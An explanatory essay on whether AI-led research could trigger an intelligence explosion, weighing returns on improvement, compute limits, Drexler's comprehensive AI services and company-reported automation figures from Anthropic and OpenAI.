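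Success on a small, quick test does not always carry over to the real task, even within AI research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

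Faster thinking helps much less when an experiment takes years. Suppose a new drug needs one year of thought and five years of trials. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would reduce the total from six years to just over five. Better judgement could help more. If one candidate drug in ten works, a company has to test ten on average to find one that does. If an AI could choose candidates well enough that half worked, the company would need to test only two. Yudkowsky has long argued that people extract far less from their evidence than an ideal reasoner could. That is probably true, but an AI would still have to learn which drugs work, and it would not learn that by getting better at speeding up programs.

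### Returns on each improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". This conclusion follows only if each gain leads to another at least as large, and later gains do not take much longer to find. If a redesign makes an AI 10% better, which lets it find another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the gains add up to only about 20%, however long the process continues.

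Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, accepted that this was the central issue and called it the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He answered those who expected sharply falling returns with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become prohibitively hard to produce.

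This evidence is relevant but indirect, because natural selection improved those brains and their owners did not design the next generation's. The evidence suggests that evolution had not run out of improvements, but it does not show how quickly a researcher would find them. Yudkowsky proposed that each side draw the returns it assumes as a curve, so that others could check the curve against history.

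### A small model of compounding

A simple model shows what such a curve implies. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's capability doubles the speed of research, but also multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^b. The number b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Since time is work divided by speed,

next period = last period × 2^b ÷ 2 = last period × 2^(b − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, three values of b lead to very different futures.

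| b | First three doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 17 and 24 months | 75 years |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. Progress speeds up if b is below 1, because research speed then grows faster than the difficulty. With b at 0.5, the periods add up to at most about 41 months, so capability would become infinite within that time. No physical system can have infinite capability, so the model must stop applying at some point.

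Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, express the same threshold in terms of r, the return to research. Doubling research input multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and self-improvement accelerates when r is above 1. In the small model, r is 1 ÷ b, so a b of 0.5 corresponds to an r of 2.

Chollet thought history already showed that self-improvement does not make progress accelerate. Science improves itself by producing tools that help scientists, yet in his view it advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists grew exponentially. In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues reported a similar pattern for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start.

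These figures are less discouraging than they look, because chips went through about 21 doublings in that time, so the work per doubling rose by only about 15% each time (1.15^21 is roughly 18). That makes b about 0.2. If researchers had become twice as fast whenever chips became twice as dense, the doublings would have come sooner and sooner. They did not, because people did most of the thinking, and denser chips do not make people think twice as fast. The model's assumption that doubling capability doubles research speed is therefore the doubtful part. Nobody knows how closely the two are linked for AI.

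### Computing power and other limits

The model also leaves out computing power. AI researchers spend much of their time and money on experiments, which need processors as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models and the rest for experiments and other training.

Suppose half of the first 12 months is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments. Let b be 0.5 for both, but assume that better AI speeds up only the thinking and that the number of processors stays the same.

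| Doubling | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 8.5 months | 12.7 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 17 months | 19.1 months |

Once experiments matter, progress slows down, although it sped up before with the same b. A better AI might need fewer experiments, though, and companies can add processors. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that the world's supply of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Better AI also brings in money to buy more. But this growth depends on factories, power stations and investors, which an AI cannot speed up by rewriting its code.

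Other limits could make a burst of progress die away. Amdahl's law applies to training too, so any step that AI can't improve limits the gain from improving the rest. A program that already uses 50% of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast on it. Suitable training data could also run short, or people might still have to make some decisions.

Parallel work can partly make up for increasing difficulty. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive faster, if enough contributors work at once and share their results. An AI company can add contributors by running more copies of a model, though each copy needs processors.

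### Progress without a self-rewriting AI

None of this requires an AI that rewrites itself. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as writing code, preparing data, running tests and comparing results. As programs take over more of these tasks, research could speed up dramatically even if each program works only on other programs. People could still choose the goals and inspect the results between steps.

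Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. It would be a large collection of specialised systems, including some that develop new ones. The collection would be general because it could produce a specialised system for almost any task, even if no single system in it was general.

This makes premise 4 less important. Yudkowsky imagined one mind that builds a new module for each domain, but Drexler's services could cover the same domains without being part of one mind. They would need data and feedback for every new specialist, just as Yudkowsky's AI would for every new module. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes recursive improvement from an AI rewriting itself. Improvement is recursive when the gains from one round increase the capacity to make more in the next, and a mixture of AI agents, people and testing programs could achieve this.

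It is less certain that research will stay divided in this way. Handing work from one service to another takes time, and a company in a hurry may prefer an agent that manages a whole project. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. These agents do longer and more varied tasks than Drexler's bounded services, but people still supervise them.

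### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic and OpenAI published several measurements of AI-led research in 2026. All the figures in the table come from the companies themselves.

| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026 | Counts code, not progress |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates productivity |
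| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their output with AI | About 4 times their output without it (median of 130 people, March 2026) | Relies on people's guesses |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Claude models rated the work |
| Time that agents work at OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday in August 2026 | A day of an agent's work may be worth more or less than a person's |

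In Anthropic's index, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude studied how people and AI had done each task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. A mistake that Claude models tend to share could therefore affect the whole index.

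OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents were not the only reason.

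Choosing what to investigate is the part of research that people have handed over to AI least. Anthropic asked Claude models what they would have done next at 129 points where its researchers had chosen badly. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The trend is interesting, but the test included only cases where a person had made a poor choice, and another Claude model judged the suggestions.

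The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, objects that Anthropic has demonstrated only faster coding under human control, and that general AI will require new ideas. Anthropic answers that ideas on the scale of the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without producing a major new idea, at least until the existing ideas run out.

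Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. This is consistent with its staff's estimates, because progress also depends on computing power. If researchers' work accounts for a third of research spending and computing power for the rest, and each contributes to progress in proportion to its cost, then quadrupling the researchers' output would make research only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as fast. People also have to check what the agents produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

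Outsiders can check little of this. METR assessed Anthropic's case about Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It warned that staff surveys of this kind are hard to rely on, and criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

### Estimating the strength of the feedback

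Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether AI progress could now sustain its own acceleration, without more staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

Efficiency here means how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is about 6.5, which means doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point on the index increases research effort by at least about 15%.

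To estimate the actual increase, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI made no difference to researchers' output at the start and quadrupled it by the end, each point added about 9% to output. At that rate, doubling efficiency would increase research effort by nearly half, but effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing. If research speed is proportional to effort, which is the simplest assumption, successive doublings of efficiency would take about 12, 16 and 22 months.

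Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that this calculation is fragile. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and they consider it very likely too high. The survey also asked about Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Correcting an overestimate would make the feedback weaker. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent improvements may have helped researchers more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, each of those would have added enough to meet the condition. Two of the paper's authors wrote for METR that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Better data on how AI companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and agents would narrow the range.

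Even if the condition held, the acceleration might not spread. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, games and mathematics and much slower progress in subjects where answers are hard to check. But they also think it could spread if an AI that was only trying to raise its benchmark scores discovered how to learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. The AI could then make progress in medicine or business with much less data, though it would still have to wait for the results of a five-year trial.
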